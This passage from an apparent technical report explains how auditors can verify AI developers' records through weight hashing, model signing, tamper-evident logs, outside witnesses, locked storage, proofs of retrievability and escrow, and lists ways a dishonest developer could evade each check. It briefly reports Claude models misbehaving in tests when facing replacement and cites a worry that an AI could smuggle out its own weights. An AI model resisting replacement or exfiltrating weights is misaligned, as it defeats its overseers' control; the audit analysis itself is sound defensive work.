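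This could change faster than it used to. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that its researchers had used an AI model to find a serious weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme, though the finding affected no system in use. Antipov (2026) reports in *Мы знаем, как взломать интернет и биткоин. Но вам не скажем* that OpenAI and Anthropic are now adding restrictions that make it harder for their models to develop such attacks. An auditor who needs evidence to last for decades can record both a SHA-256 and a SHA-3 hash of every file. A forger would then need two files that match under both functions, which have different designs.

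### The same model with a different hash

Two copies of the same model may have different hashes. If a developer repacks a checkpoint from a hundred 20 GB shards into fifty 40 GB shards, the weights and the model's answers stay the same, but none of the new file hashes match the old ones. Saving the weights in another file format, or storing them at 1 byte each instead of 2, also changes the hashes. An auditor who searches the developer's storage for a known hash will miss all of these copies.

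*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) points out that developers must hash and sign a model again whenever they fine-tune it, lower its precision or remove some of its weights. It estimates that a company with 10,000 model versions averaging 50 GB would need 50 to 100 hours to hash them one after another on ordinary processors. That is too slow to repeat every day but practical for an occasional audit.

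To handle a new shard layout or file format, the developer can hash the weights instead of the files. Model files store weights in named blocks called tensors, so the manifest can list a hash for each tensor along with its name, shape and number format. These hashes stay the same however the developer divides the tensors among files, as long as the developer and auditor write out the numbers in the same way before hashing.

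Converting a model to a different precision changes its weights, and therefore its tensor hashes. The auditor can still check the converted file by running the developer's conversion program on the original checkpoint and hashing the output. If the program always gives the same output for the same input, the hash should match that of the converted file. This works only if the developer kept the original checkpoint, the program and its settings. Otherwise the auditor has to compare the models' weights or answers statistically, which can also reveal altered copies of a model.

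### Hashes that give the data away

An unsalted hash lets people check a guess about the data, and some evaluation data is easy to guess. Suppose a developer commits to a test score without publishing it by hashing a file that contains only a number from 0.0 to 100.0. There are 1,001 possible scores, so anyone can hash them all instantly and see which one matches. Multiple-choice answers are even easier to guess. A model's weights are normally far too long to guess, but if the developer is using an unmodified public model, anyone can identify it by comparing its hash with those of public models.

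A salt prevents this, but each entry needs its own. If a developer used one salt for a whole set of answers, opening the first answer would reveal the salt, and anyone could then guess the rest. Each leaf of a Merkle tree also needs its own salt, because every proof discloses some neighboring hashes. The developer must also keep the salts safe. If it loses them, it cannot show what it committed to, and the auditor cannot tell whether the loss was accidental or deliberate. Leaving a sealed copy of the salts with a third party avoids this problem.

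Police use databases of hashes to find known illegal images on seized drives. An auditor could search a manifest for known pirated books in the same way, but not if the developer has salted the hashes. One solution is for the developer to publish salted hashes and give the auditor the unsalted ones in confidence.

### Questions a hash cannot answer

A hash contains no date, so a developer could create a manifest today and say it describes last year's files, and the hashes would match. SWGDE notes that a hash protects evidence only from the moment someone makes it, and only if they store it securely, so it advises examiners to hash files as early as they can. An outside timestamp can prove that a manifest existed by a certain day, but not that the files are as old as the developer says.

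A hash cannot show that a file is the model the developer says it is. If the manifest labels an abandoned experiment "production model", the hash will still match. The auditor has to load and run the file and compare its answers with those of the service customers use. Even a good match leaves some doubt, because closely related checkpoints can give very similar answers.

Hashing also cannot detect files missing from the manifest, because the tree, the proofs and the signature are all valid without them. The auditor can only compare the manifest with other records, such as storage bills and training logs, and ask about any gaps.

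### Signed models

Developers can use an existing standard for this, OpenSSF Model Signing, which the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that signing a model produces a small separate file, which lists the hash of every file in the model and carries one signature over the whole list. The standard can also cover datasets. A single signature is safer than one per file because, as Red Hat notes, people can mix separately signed files from different versions, and each file will still pass verification.

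The signer can use an ordinary private key or Sigstore, a signing service for open-source software. With Sigstore, the signer logs in through a provider such as Google or Microsoft and receives a certificate that ties a new key to that account for about ten minutes, so companies do not have to guard a key for years. Sigstore then records the signature in a public log. A developer that wants to keep unreleased models secret can run a private copy of Sigstore, but an auditor should then trust the log less because the developer controls it.

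The auditor must also find out independently whose key it is, because the signature file may contain a certificate that the signer issued to itself, and anyone can put a company's name on such a certificate.

NVIDIA and Google's Kaggle have built the signing standard into their model-sharing sites, according to OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025). Fewer than 2 percent of models used an older signing option on Hugging Face. A signature shows who made a claim but does not prove that the claim is true.

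### Bills of materials and attested pipelines

An AI bill of materials records what went into a model, including the datasets, software and settings. Two common formats are CycloneDX and SPDX, but Sharif objects in a 2026 draft proposal that both record a model's ancestry without any cryptographic check. If the developer fills in the bill of materials by hand, the auditor still has to trust the developer that it is accurate.

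In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) try to solve this by having the training platform generate the record. The customer uploads a dataset, a model and settings, but cannot run its own code on the platform. The platform trains the model, hashes the inputs and outputs, notes the software environment, and signs the record with its own key. An auditor can later upload a file and check whether it matches the record. If the operator is honest and the platform is secure, this record is much better evidence than the customer's statement, because the platform had direct access to the files used in training.

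Writing the record took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds on average, whether training lasted 13 seconds or almost four minutes. The researchers varied only the number of training passes over the same data, so this does not show that writing the record would be as quick for large files. At the speed Meiklejohn and colleagues reached with Llama, hashing a 40 TB dataset would take over nine hours, which is still a small part of a training run lasting months.

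AIBoMGen is a proof of concept and far from ready for use at a leading AI company. It supports only a few simple kinds of training in one software framework, TensorFlow, and signs everything with a single key, so anyone who stole that key could forge any record. It also cannot detect harmful data that is in a valid format. The bigger obstacle is that large developers train on their own computers with their own code. To use a neutral platform, they would have to give an outsider control of the training system or rely on secure hardware to report what ran.

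*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) instead proposes checking claims whenever a model moves from one stage to the next. Each model would come with signed statements about its data, code, settings, test results and security scans. Every statement would include the model's hash, so nobody could reuse the statement for another model. An automatic gate would allow the model through, block it, or quarantine it until someone supplies the missing evidence. In the paper's example, a team downloads a checkpoint that has no known signer and comes in a format that can run hidden code when opened. The gate quarantines the checkpoint and records what is missing.

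Tan and colleagues have published a design and a test plan but no measurements, so they haven't yet shown how often the gate would stop a bad model or hold up a good one. They accept that it could miss subtle hidden behavior in the weights. Its records would still help an auditor see which models entered the company's systems without proper evidence and who made an exception for them. But the company runs the gate and keeps the records, so the auditor also needs some assurance that nobody has edited them.

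## Logs that show whether they have been altered

Companies that train AI models already keep many logs, but usually in files or databases that an administrator can edit without leaving a trace. A tamper-evident log lets an auditor detect such an edit afterwards, though it cannot prevent one. Detection depends mostly on whether someone outside the company kept a record of the log's earlier state.

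### What the log should record

In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose recording technical events and human decisions in a single chronological log. Software records technical events as they happen, such as the registration of a dataset, the start of a training run or an evaluation. People add approvals, waivers (permissions to skip a normal control under stated conditions) and formal statements about matters such as licensing. Every entry includes the time, the person or program responsible, and fixed identifiers for the model and dataset, so an auditor can retrieve the whole history of one model. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a bank whose chatbot gives a customer bad mortgage advice. Without such a log, the bank has to search experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads to find out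 which version was running and who had approved it.

Their examples for training end with saving and registering a checkpoint. An auditor who wants to know what a developer holds or has deleted needs more than that, so the log should include:

- every version of a dataset, with its hash and source
- every training run started, stopped or restarted, with its code, settings, dataset and number of chips
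- every checkpoint saved, copied or deleted, with its hash and location
- every evaluation, including failed and abandoned ones, with the hash of the checkpoint tested
- every approval and waiver, with the reasons and the name of the person who gave it

The researchers built a small Python library that adds the log to an ordinary training script in a few lines of code.

### Chaining the entries

The library links its entries in a hash chain, in which each entry's hash also covers the hash before it. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses the fixed word GENESIS. For a log of five entries:

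c₁ = H(GENESIS ‖ entry 1)  
c₂ = H(c₁ ‖ entry 2)  
c₃ = H(c₂ ‖ entry 3)  
c₄ = H(c₃ ‖ entry 4)  
c₅ = H(c₄ ‖ entry 5)

Suppose somebody later changes "failed" to "passed" in entry 3:

| Entry | Original text | Original hash | Correct hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dataset D4 registered | c₁ | c₁ |
| 2 | Training run 17 started on D4 | c₂ | c₂ |
| 3 | Checkpoint 17-A failed its safety test | c₃ | c₃′ |
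| 4 | Checkpoint 17-A copied to the release server | c₄ | c₄′ |
| 5 | Release of 17-A approved | c₅ | c₅′ |

An auditor who recalculates the chain gets c₃′ for the edited entry, while the log still holds c₃, so the edit is obvious. The editor can replace c₃ with c₃′, but then entry 4's hash no longer matches, because it was calculated from c₃. Anyone with full control of the log can also recalculate the hashes for entries 4 and 5, producing a chain that passes every check. This changes the last hash from c₅ to c₅′, so an auditor can detect the edit only if someone else recorded c₅.

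Truncating the log is even easier, because deleting entries 4 and 5 leaves the first three as a valid chain. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has truncated the log, but this is true only if the auditor already knows the last hash or the number of entries.

*BioFirewall* (2026) describes a system for screening the work of AI agents that design genomes. The paper acknowledges that the chain in the system's log can reveal accidental damage and tampering by people with limited access, but not a rewrite by an administrator. A developer under audit administers its own log, so a chain that never leaves the company gives auditors little evidence of the company's honesty.

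### Replacing the key after every entry

A developer could protect the entries with a secret key, so that nobody could recalculate the chain without it. But the machine that writes the log has to hold the key, and an intruder who takes over the machine gets the key too. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, get around this by replacing the key after every entry and destroying the old one. The machine uses the key to compute a tag for the entry (a message authentication code, or MAC), then hashes the key to make the next one:

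tag₃ = MAC(k₃, c₃)  
k₄ = H(k₃), and the machine erases k₃

An intruder who arrives after entry 5 finds only k₆, the key for the next entry. The intruder cannot reverse the hash to recover k₃, and so cannot make a valid tag for an altered entry 3. A trusted machine elsewhere holds the starting key, k₁, and can use it to work out every later key and check every tag.

When logging ends normally, the machine writes a closing entry and erases its last key. An intruder who cut the log back to entry 3 would need k₄ to write a new closing entry, but k₄ no longer exists. A log still in use has no closing entry, so it is harder to spot if it has been shortened. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) treats truncation as a threat to any system that stores readable tags beside its entries, and its system, Nitro, encrypts the tags.

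Schneier and Kelsey accept that nothing can protect entries written after the break-in, because the machine then records whatever the intruder wants. A dishonest developer has that control from the first entry, and could keep the old keys. The method is more useful when the developer is honest and suspects that a hacker or employee copied a checkpoint and then tried to hide it. Schneier and Kelsey also point out that a machine with a constant, reliable link to the trusted one can send each entry there immediately, which removes the problem. An auditor could run the trusted machine if the developer were willing to let an outsider hold its whole log.

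### Proving that the log has only grown

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) assumes that whoever keeps the log may be dishonest. Each time the logger adds an event, it has to sign and publish a new commitment to the whole log so far. Auditors keep these commitments and can demand two kinds of proof. An inclusion proof shows that a particular event is in the log, and a consistency proof shows that a later version of the log still contains everything in an earlier one.

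With a hash chain, either proof involves every entry in between. Crosby and Wallach's history tree avoids this by arranging the entries as the leaves of a Merkle tree, with empty places for entries still to come. Suppose the auditor kept the top value when the log had three entries, and it now has five. If h₁ to h₅ are the hashes of the single entries, h₁₂ is H(h₁ ‖ h₂), and ∅ marks an empty place, then:

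old top = H( h₁₂ ‖ H(h₃ ‖ ∅) )  
new top = H( H( h₁₂ ‖ H(h₃ ‖ h₄) ) ‖ H( H(h₅ ‖ ∅) ‖ ∅ ) )

The developer sends h₁₂, h₃, h₄ and h₅. The auditor calculates both top values from these four hashes and compares them with the values the developer signed. If both match, the first three entries are the same in both versions. The auditor can check this without reading any of those entries.

Proofs stay small because they need at most two hashes for each level of the tree. A log of 80 million events has 27 levels, so a proof needs at most 54 hashes. In the researchers' prototype, a complete proof for a randomly chosen event in a log of that size took about 3 kilobytes. A hash chain would need an average of 40 million 20-byte hashes, or 800 megabytes.

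The tree can also carry labels. If the developer labels every entry that records a deleted checkpoint, it can later give the auditor a list of those entries with a proof that it has left none out. The proof covers only deletions that somebody logged and labeled correctly.

These proofs help only if somebody asks for them. Crosby and Wallach warn that a logger who knows that nobody will check a commitment is free to tamper with the events behind it. Their design also relies on honest clients, the machines that report events, to pass the commitments on to auditors. An AI company owns these machines and also keeps the log, so the auditor should collect the commitments directly and as soon as they appear.

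### Anchoring the log outside the company

An outside anchor is a record of the log's state that the developer cannot change. One kind is a trusted timestamp. The developer sends a hash to a timestamping service, which adds the date and time and signs the result.

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) proposes linking certificates to stop a time-stamping service from signing a false date for a favored customer. Each certificate contains material from the one before, and each customer also learns who received the next. To back-date a document, the service would have to include it in certificates that other customers already hold. It could still fabricate a whole chain of certificates, but to avoid detection the chain would have to be longer than any challenger was willing to follow.

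A timestamp sets only a latest possible date for a document. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) explain that to show a document was made after a certain moment, it has to contain something that nobody could have predicted before then. An auditor could therefore send the developer a random number to put in the log every morning, and require a timestamp on the log's top value every evening. Any entry chained between the two must have been added to the log that day.

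Public transparency logs go further by letting anyone check the entries. The best known, Certificate Transparency, covers the certificates that certification authorities issue to websites to prove their identity. Website owners can check the logs for certificates that an authority should not have issued. Each log gives a signed timestamp for every certificate it accepts. If the log later cannot prove that it contains the certificate, Laurie's *Certificate Transparency* (2013) counts this as evidence that the log has not operated correctly.

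AI developers will not publish log entries about unreleased models. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026), an early draft of an internet standard, proposes keeping the entries private and sending out only a signed summary of the log. (Mih calls this summary a checkpoint, but it is not a saved model.) Each summary gives the number of entries and a commitment to all of them, along with the same two details from the previous summary. The developer declares in advance the longest gap it will leave between summaries, so a missing one is easy to notice.

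The summaries go to witnesses, outside parties who sign each new summary after checking that it extends the last one they accepted. A witness that finds a mismatch must refuse to sign and treat the mismatch as evidence that somebody changed the log. Witnesses never see the entries, so they cannot later supply a lost one. Under the draft's rules, a witness that the developer runs doesn't count.

Witnesses already exist for logs of published software. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes 15 small devices, called ArmoredWitnesses, held by trusted custodians around the world. One team, TrustFabric, is behind the whole network, so the devices' signatures are less independent than signatures from 15 separate organizations would be.

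Alternatively, a developer can publish the log's top value on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tried this in *Agent Flight Recorder*, using a test network and a log of AI agents' actions. From 100 trial transactions, they estimate that publishing one value for each batch of 100 events would cost $2.30 for 100,000 events, or 1,000 values. At the same price, publishing a value every hour for a year would cost about $20.

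They recommend a blockchain mainly for parties who have not agreed on a neutral intermediary in advance. Evaluators working under a contract can agree on a timestamping service or witness at the start, which may be cheaper and simpler. A blockchain would be more useful in a lawsuit that nobody foresaw. Either way, someone has to preserve the log itself, because nobody can reconstruct lost entries from a hash.

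### What such a log cannot show

An entry can be false when it is written, and a log that reveals alterations won't reveal that. If an engineer writes that run 17 used dataset D4 when it used D5, the hashes, signatures and witnesses will all confirm that the entry is unchanged. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* separates checking that a log works correctly from checking that its entries are sound, and warns that people often do only some of the checks. Entries recorded automatically leave fewer chances to lie than entries typed by hand. If an entry includes a file's hash, the auditor can also ask for the file and check that its hash matches.

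A developer can leave an event out of a log more easily than it can lie about it. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not aim for completeness, because their system can protect only the events that reach it. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) designed a ledger for scientific training runs that keeps every submitted attempt, including rejected ones. But scientists can try as many versions as they like before submitting one, and the ledger does not record the unsubmitted versions.

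*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, proposes that browsers and similar software refuse any certificate that is not in a log, which would force certificate authorities to log them all. A developer could likewise set its computers to refuse to start a training run or delete a checkpoint without a receipt from the log. Staff with enough access could still bypass this check, but only deliberately. An auditor can also search for entries that imply another is missing, such as an evaluation of a checkpoint that no logged run saved.

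To check whether entries have been deleted from the end of a log, the auditor compares the log and its number of entries with the latest summary held by an outside witness. Entries added after that summary are not protected. If the developer sends one summary a day, it can delete up to a day of recent entries without contradicting any witness's summary. Sending summaries more often shortens this period and leaves less time to back-date an entry.

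A developer might also keep two versions of the log and show one to a regulator and the other to a court. Each version would pass every internal check. The regulator and the court's expert could expose this by comparing signed summaries and asking for a consistency proof between them, but they may not know of each other. Witnesses help, though a contributor to the mailing list of Sigsum, a transparency log project, noted in 2022 that a witness's signature means only that the witness has not seen a second version, so one could still exist. Auditors should therefore look for signatures from several witnesses with no ties to the developer or to each other.

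The developer usually holds the key that signs the log, so it can rewrite the log and sign it again. It could also disown an embarrassing entry by claiming that the key was stolen. Witnesses who keep old summaries of the log can expose a rewrite, because the new version won't match those summaries. Mih notes that a thief with the key could sign false additions but could not replace the history that witnesses already hold. The auditor could also be given the starting key in Schneier and Kelsey's method, but the keys that check the tags can also create them, so the developer could accuse the auditor of forging entries.

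A log with no outside anchor could be entirely invented. A prototype that Crosby and Wallach tested in 2009 processed 1,750 events a second on one processor core. At that speed, a developer with no log could chain and sign 100,000 invented entries in about a minute, with dates going back years. Even if the entries are genuine, a developer that assembles them only at the end of a period can leave out any it wants to hide, and no later check of the log will reveal the omission. Cryptography cannot fix either problem afterwards. The auditor should treat such a log as written on the day of its first outside anchor, and look elsewhere for evidence about earlier events.

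### Comparing the log with other records

Auditors' best sources are records that other people made for other purposes. A cloud company's bill shows how many chips the developer rented and for how long. The job scheduler, which assigns work to machines, lists each job with its start and end times. Access systems record who logged in or entered a building, and when.

Cloud bills and scheduler records differ in how independent they are of the developer. The auditor should get the bill from the cloud company, since the developer could alter its own copy. The auditor still has to trust the cloud company. The scheduler usually belongs to the developer, but somebody who wanted to hide a training run would have to alter the scheduler's records to match the log, which takes more work and may involve another team.

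The auditor has to compare the log with the bill and the scheduler's records in both directions. Picking some training runs from the log and checking that they also appear in the other two may expose invented entries. To find missing entries, the auditor has to start from the bill or the scheduler's records and look for each job in the log. This checks particular events, and accounting for all of a developer's computing time is a much larger task.

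Suppose the log shows that run 17 used 1,024 chips and stopped after six days, but the cloud bill charges for the same chips for nine days:

log: 6 days × 24 hours × 1,024 chips = 147,456 chip-hours  
bill: 9 days × 24 hours × 1,024 chips = 221,184 chip-hours  
difference: 73,728 chip-hours

The developer may have reserved and paid for the chips for nine days but left them idle for three, or another team may have used them for a job that the log lists separately. But the training may also have continued for three more days and produced a checkpoint that the log omits.

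The scheduler's list should show whether any job ran in those three days. Storage records are a useful second check, because idle chips do not save checkpoints, and a full checkpoint of a one-trillion-parameter model takes up 14 TB. If the cloud company's records show several 14 TB files arriving after the run supposedly stopped, the developer will have to explain them. If nothing arrived and the scheduler lists no jobs, the chips were more likely idle, although a run could have saved its checkpoints somewhere else.

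## Storage that resists change, and proofs that a file is still held

A log can show that somebody deleted a record, but it cannot restore it. Developers can protect important records in write-once storage, which prevents anyone from changing or deleting a record until a set date. This suits logs, manifests and test results. A developer may have to keep a model's weights for decades without showing them to anyone, so the auditor also needs a way to check from outside that the developer still has them.

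### How a retention lock works

Cloud companies offer write-once storage as a setting in their object stores. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two modes. In governance mode, most users cannot delete a locked file or change its lock, but the customer can give chosen staff permission to do both. Amazon's web console includes the override by default, so these staff may delete a locked file there without noticing the lock.

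In compliance mode, nobody can delete the file or shorten its retention period, not even the root user, who controls everything else in the account, though the customer can lengthen the period. The only way to remove the file early is to delete the whole account. Akamai's *Use Object Lock to protect data* describes the same arrangement at another provider and adds that even Akamai cannot remove the file early.

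AWS also offers a legal hold, which has no end date. Any user with the right permission can remove it at any time, so a hold that the developer controls protects a file only from people without that permission. An event hold may be better for a lawsuit of unknown length. It keeps the file locked until somebody releases the hold, and for a fixed time afterward, such as a year.

Each lock covers one version of a file. Staff can still upload a new version under the same name, and anyone who asks for the file by name will get the new one. An ordinary delete command appears to succeed, but it only adds a marker that hides the file, and the locked version remains. The auditor should therefore record the version's identifier and ask for a list of all versions. The auditor also has to check the lock on each one, because a file's own setting overrides the store's default.

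### The rule for securities brokers

US securities regulation has long relied on such storage. Under SEC Rule 17a-4, brokers that kept records electronically had to keep them only in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase. The SEC's *Statement on Final Rule Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements* traces this requirement to 1997, when write-once storage could mean burning a CD.

In October 2022 the regulator added an alternative, which the SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023) explains. A broker may now use an ordinary system if it keeps a complete, time-stamped audit trail showing every change and deletion, when it happened and, where applicable, who made it. The trail must also hold enough information to re-create the original record.

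An audit trail suits small records that change for good reasons, such as approvals and dataset descriptions. It has little advantage for checkpoints, because to re-create an overwritten 14 TB checkpoint, a developer would need to have kept the original. It is also weaker evidence than a compliance-mode lock if the developer is dishonest, because the developer's own administrators may run the system that writes the trail, whereas the cloud company enforces the lock.

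The text of the rule, in eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, requires a broker that chooses write-once storage to also have an audit system that accounts for what goes in. Whichever storage option it chooses, the broker must automatically verify that its storage process is complete and accurate, and must have a backup or similar redundancy. If a cloud company holds the records, that company must promise the regulator not to impede access to them. The rule does not cover AI developers as such, but an audit contract could copy these terms.

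### What a lock proves

A compliance-mode lock is good evidence that a stored file has not changed since the provider received it. The provider also records when each version arrived, so the auditor has a date that the developer did not write. But a lock, like a hash, cannot show that the file was accurate or correctly labeled when it arrived.

The protection also lasts only as long as the account and the provider do. A developer that owns the account can close it, so a third party should own any account that holds important evidence. If the developer runs the storage software on its own disks, its administrators can reach the disks directly, so the auditor should rely much less on the lock.

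A very long lock can also cause trouble. If a developer locked a model's weights for thirty years and in the fifth year a court ordered it to delete them, the developer could comply only by closing the account. Locking the weights for a year at a time and extending the lock before it expires, which compliance mode allows, would be safer. The auditor could then check each year that the developer had renewed the lock.

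### Checking a large file from a distance

If a developer says it still holds a 2 TB model, asking for the file's hash proves little, because the developer could have saved the hash and deleted the model. *PORs* (Juels and Kaliski, 2007) describes a simple remedy. Before the file goes into storage, the auditor chooses a secret random key, computes a hash that depends on both the key and the file, and keeps the result. Later the auditor reveals the key and asks for the same hash, which the developer can compute only if it still has the file.

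Each key works once, and the developer has to read the whole file every time. Juels and Kaliski consider this too burdensome for an archive that faces frequent checks. The burden is smaller for a few retired models. At the speed Meiklejohn and colleagues reached with Llama, hashing 2 TB takes about 28 minutes, so the auditor could prepare thirty keys at the start and use one a year.

For thousands of checkpoints, or for weekly checks, sampling is cheaper. Ateniese, Burns and colleagues (2007), in *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores*, introduced a method that reads only a few random blocks of the file. A longer version of the work, *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, sets it out in four steps:

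1. **Setup.** The auditor divides the file into blocks and uses a secret key to compute a tag for each one. The tag depends on the block's content and position. The developer stores the file and the tags, and the auditor keeps the key.
2. **Challenge.** The auditor picks some blocks at random, and a random multiplier for each.
3. **Response.** The developer combines the chosen blocks into one short value and their tags into another, and sends both.
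4. **Check.** The auditor uses the key to test whether the two values agree.

The method treats each block as a very large number, b. The tag for block i is:

Tᵢ = ( h(Wᵢ) · g^bᵢ )^d mod N

Here h is a hash function, Wᵢ is a secret label that includes the block's position, g and N are public numbers, and d is secret. If the auditor asks about blocks 1 and 2 with multipliers a₁ and a₂, and sends g^s for a secret random number s, the developer returns:

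T = T₁^a₁ · T₂^a₂ mod N  
ρ = H( (g^s)^(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) mod N )

The auditor holds another secret number, e, which undoes d. The auditor raises T to the power e and divides out the labels, which leaves g^(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂), then raises that to the power s, hashes it and compares the result with ρ. The multipliers change each time, so the developer cannot pass by storing sums of blocks instead of the blocks.

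In the researchers' example, a 4 GB file has a million blocks and 128 MB of tags. The challenge is 168 bytes and the response is 148 bytes. These figures assume 1,024-bit keys, which are now too short to be secure, but both messages would still be tiny with longer keys.

### How much a sample can find

If 1 percent of the blocks are missing, each random pick has a 99 percent chance of landing on a surviving block. The chance that 460 picks find the loss is:

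1 − 0.99⁴⁶⁰ ≈ 0.99

The size of the file hardly matters. For a 2 TB model split into 477,000 blocks of 4 MiB, the developer would read about 1.9 GB, or a thousandth of the file.

Small losses are much harder to find. If only one block is missing, the same test has this chance of finding it:

460 ÷ 477,000 ≈ 0.001

A test would detect the missing block about once in a thousand tries, so an auditor who repeated it every month for thirty years would have only a 29 percent chance of noticing. The block would hold about two million weights, and without it the file would no longer match its hash.

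Proofs of retrievability deal with this by adding spare data, so that the developer can repair small losses. Juels and Kaliski use an error-correcting code that turns every 223 blocks into 255. They encrypt the result, mix in random check values called sentinels, and shuffle everything into a secret order. To test the file, the auditor names the positions of some sentinels and asks for their values. The developer cannot tell sentinels from data, so it cannot discard much of the file without losing sentinels too.

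In their worked example, a 2 GB file with a million sentinels grows by about 15 percent. Each test uses up 1,000 sentinels, so the auditor can run one test a day for almost three years. If somebody has damaged 0.5 percent of the file, one test finds the damage at least 71 percent of the time, and the chance that twelve tests all miss it is below one in a million. The chance that such damage is beyond repair is below 1 in 200,000.

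The same code would add about 0.3 TB to the 2 TB model. If the auditor can tell which blocks are missing, the code can replace up to 32 in every group of 255. If 1 percent of blocks were lost at random, all the data would almost certainly be recoverable. A random loss of 5 percent would have about a 0.15 percent chance of making some data unrecoverable, but checking 460 randomly picked blocks would miss a loss that large less than once in ten billion tests.

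Shuffling the whole file makes it awkward to use. *Robust Remote Data Checking*, by Curtmola, Khan and Burns, also combines error correction with sampling, and the longer paper by Ateniese and colleagues shows that shuffling and encrypting only the spare blocks is enough. The original file stays readable, so a developer could still load the model from it. Ateniese and colleagues estimate that, with reasonable settings, error correction cuts the chance of undetected, permanent damage from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 billion.

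Secret shuffling matters most when the holder might delete parts of a file to save money, as a cheap storage company could. An AI developer would save very little by deleting a few blocks of a model. It is more likely to damage a few blocks by accident, which error correction can repair, or to delete a whole model, which the first test would reveal.

### When the developer owns the file

Researchers designed these methods for customers who distrust a storage company. The customer prepares the file and keeps the key, and the company has to answer the customer's challenges. In an AI audit, the developer owns the file, and if it also held the key, it could answer correctly without keeping the real model. The auditor therefore has to carry out the setup, perhaps during a supervised inspection, and leave with only the key.

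With a Merkle tree, the auditor doesn't need the secret key. If the manifest already holds the tree's top value, the auditor can ask for random chunks and check each one with a short proof. But the auditor sees the chunks, and 460 of them contain about 1.9 GB of weights, so the developer may insist on running the check on its own premises.

Juels and Kaliski also foresaw that lawyers in a court case could use the tests to check that the other side has archived the documents on its manifest, before the lawyers have permission to read them. But a developer can pass every test and still refuse to hand over the file. The tests also detect a loss without preventing it.

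### A promise to keep old models

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it deploys for significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) gives several reasons, including research on old models, users' attachment to them, and the possibility that models have morally relevant preferences. Some Claude models had also misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, wrote that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs.

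The promise does not cover intermediate checkpoints, abandoned training runs or training data, so an auditor who needs those must secure them separately. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) adds an exception for "extreme cases", such as a legal duty to delete the weights. It also says the company will try to preserve the weights if the company ceases to exist.

Anthropic gives outsiders no way to check any of this. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, requests to retired models fail, so a customer cannot tell from a failed request whether the company has archived the model or deleted it.

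A 2026 proposal for a public "proof of retention" would fill this gap. When archiving a model, a developer would register the file's hash, then regularly publish a short proof that it still holds the file. Storing a model of several terabytes would cost a few hundred dollars a year, according to the proposal. Because no auditor would send the challenges, the random choices would have to come from a public source that the developer cannot control.

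The proposal says that anyone could check the proof and that it would reveal nothing about the file. In the publicly checkable method from the longer paper by Ateniese and colleagues, however, each response contains a weighted sum of the sampled blocks. This leaks very little about a file of this size, but a developer that wanted to reveal nothing would need a zero-knowledge proof.

A more serious weakness, noted in the proposal, is that a developer could register and keep a file of zeros instead of a model. This would take little storage, because a file of identical blocks compresses to little more than one block. An auditor must therefore first confirm that the registered hash comes from a real model. This is easiest before the developer retires the model, while the auditor can still compare its answers with the public service's. After that, the auditor has to rely on saved prompts and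 answers, or on records from the time of release.

### Escrow and copies held by auditors

A proof of retention does not help if the developer goes bankrupt or refuses to release the file. The alternative is to place a copy with the auditor or in escrow, where a neutral third party keeps it and releases it under agreed conditions.

| Arrangement | Extra copies | Strength of the evidence | Main risk |
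|---|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps the file and answers challenges | None | Shows that the file was intact at each test | Developer withholds the file or closes down |
| Escrow agent keeps an encrypted copy | One, unreadable without the key | Copy survives the developer | Somebody loses or withholds the key |
| Auditor keeps a readable copy | One, usable by any thief | Auditor can test the model at any time | Theft |

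An auditor's own copy is the strongest evidence, but few auditors can guard a leading model as well as its developer. Encrypted escrow is a reasonable compromise if several parties each hold part of the key, so that no single party can open the file or block its release. The auditor still has to check the file before encryption, because the escrow agent cannot tell an encrypted model from encrypted zeros.

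Some models may be too dangerous for even their developer to keep. In *On model weight preservation*, Häggström imagines that Anthropic has to quickly shut down an AI with dangerous abilities in areas such as biological weapons or hacking. He argues that keeping the weights could be reckless, because an outsider might steal them or an AI might smuggle them out, so Anthropic should break its promise to preserve them. An auditor who needs evidence about such a model should test it before the developer deletes it, and keep the results and the file's hash.

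## Checking that a model came from the declared training data

Sealed logs and storage proofs can show that a developer still holds a model and has not rewritten its records, but they don't show where the model came from. If a log records that run 17 trained on dataset D4, the most direct check is to rerun part of it and see whether it produces the recorded result. To do this, the auditor needs a training transcript, meaning the ordered data, code, settings and checkpoints that the developer says produced the model.

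The idea grew out of disputes over ownership. In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed "proof of learning", in which somebody who claims to have trained a model supplies its saved checkpoints, and a verifier repeats the training between some of them. The method only has to defeat a thief who wants to use less computing power than the real training took. But a developer with illegal data to hide has already done the real training, and might use as much computing power again to produce a false account of it.

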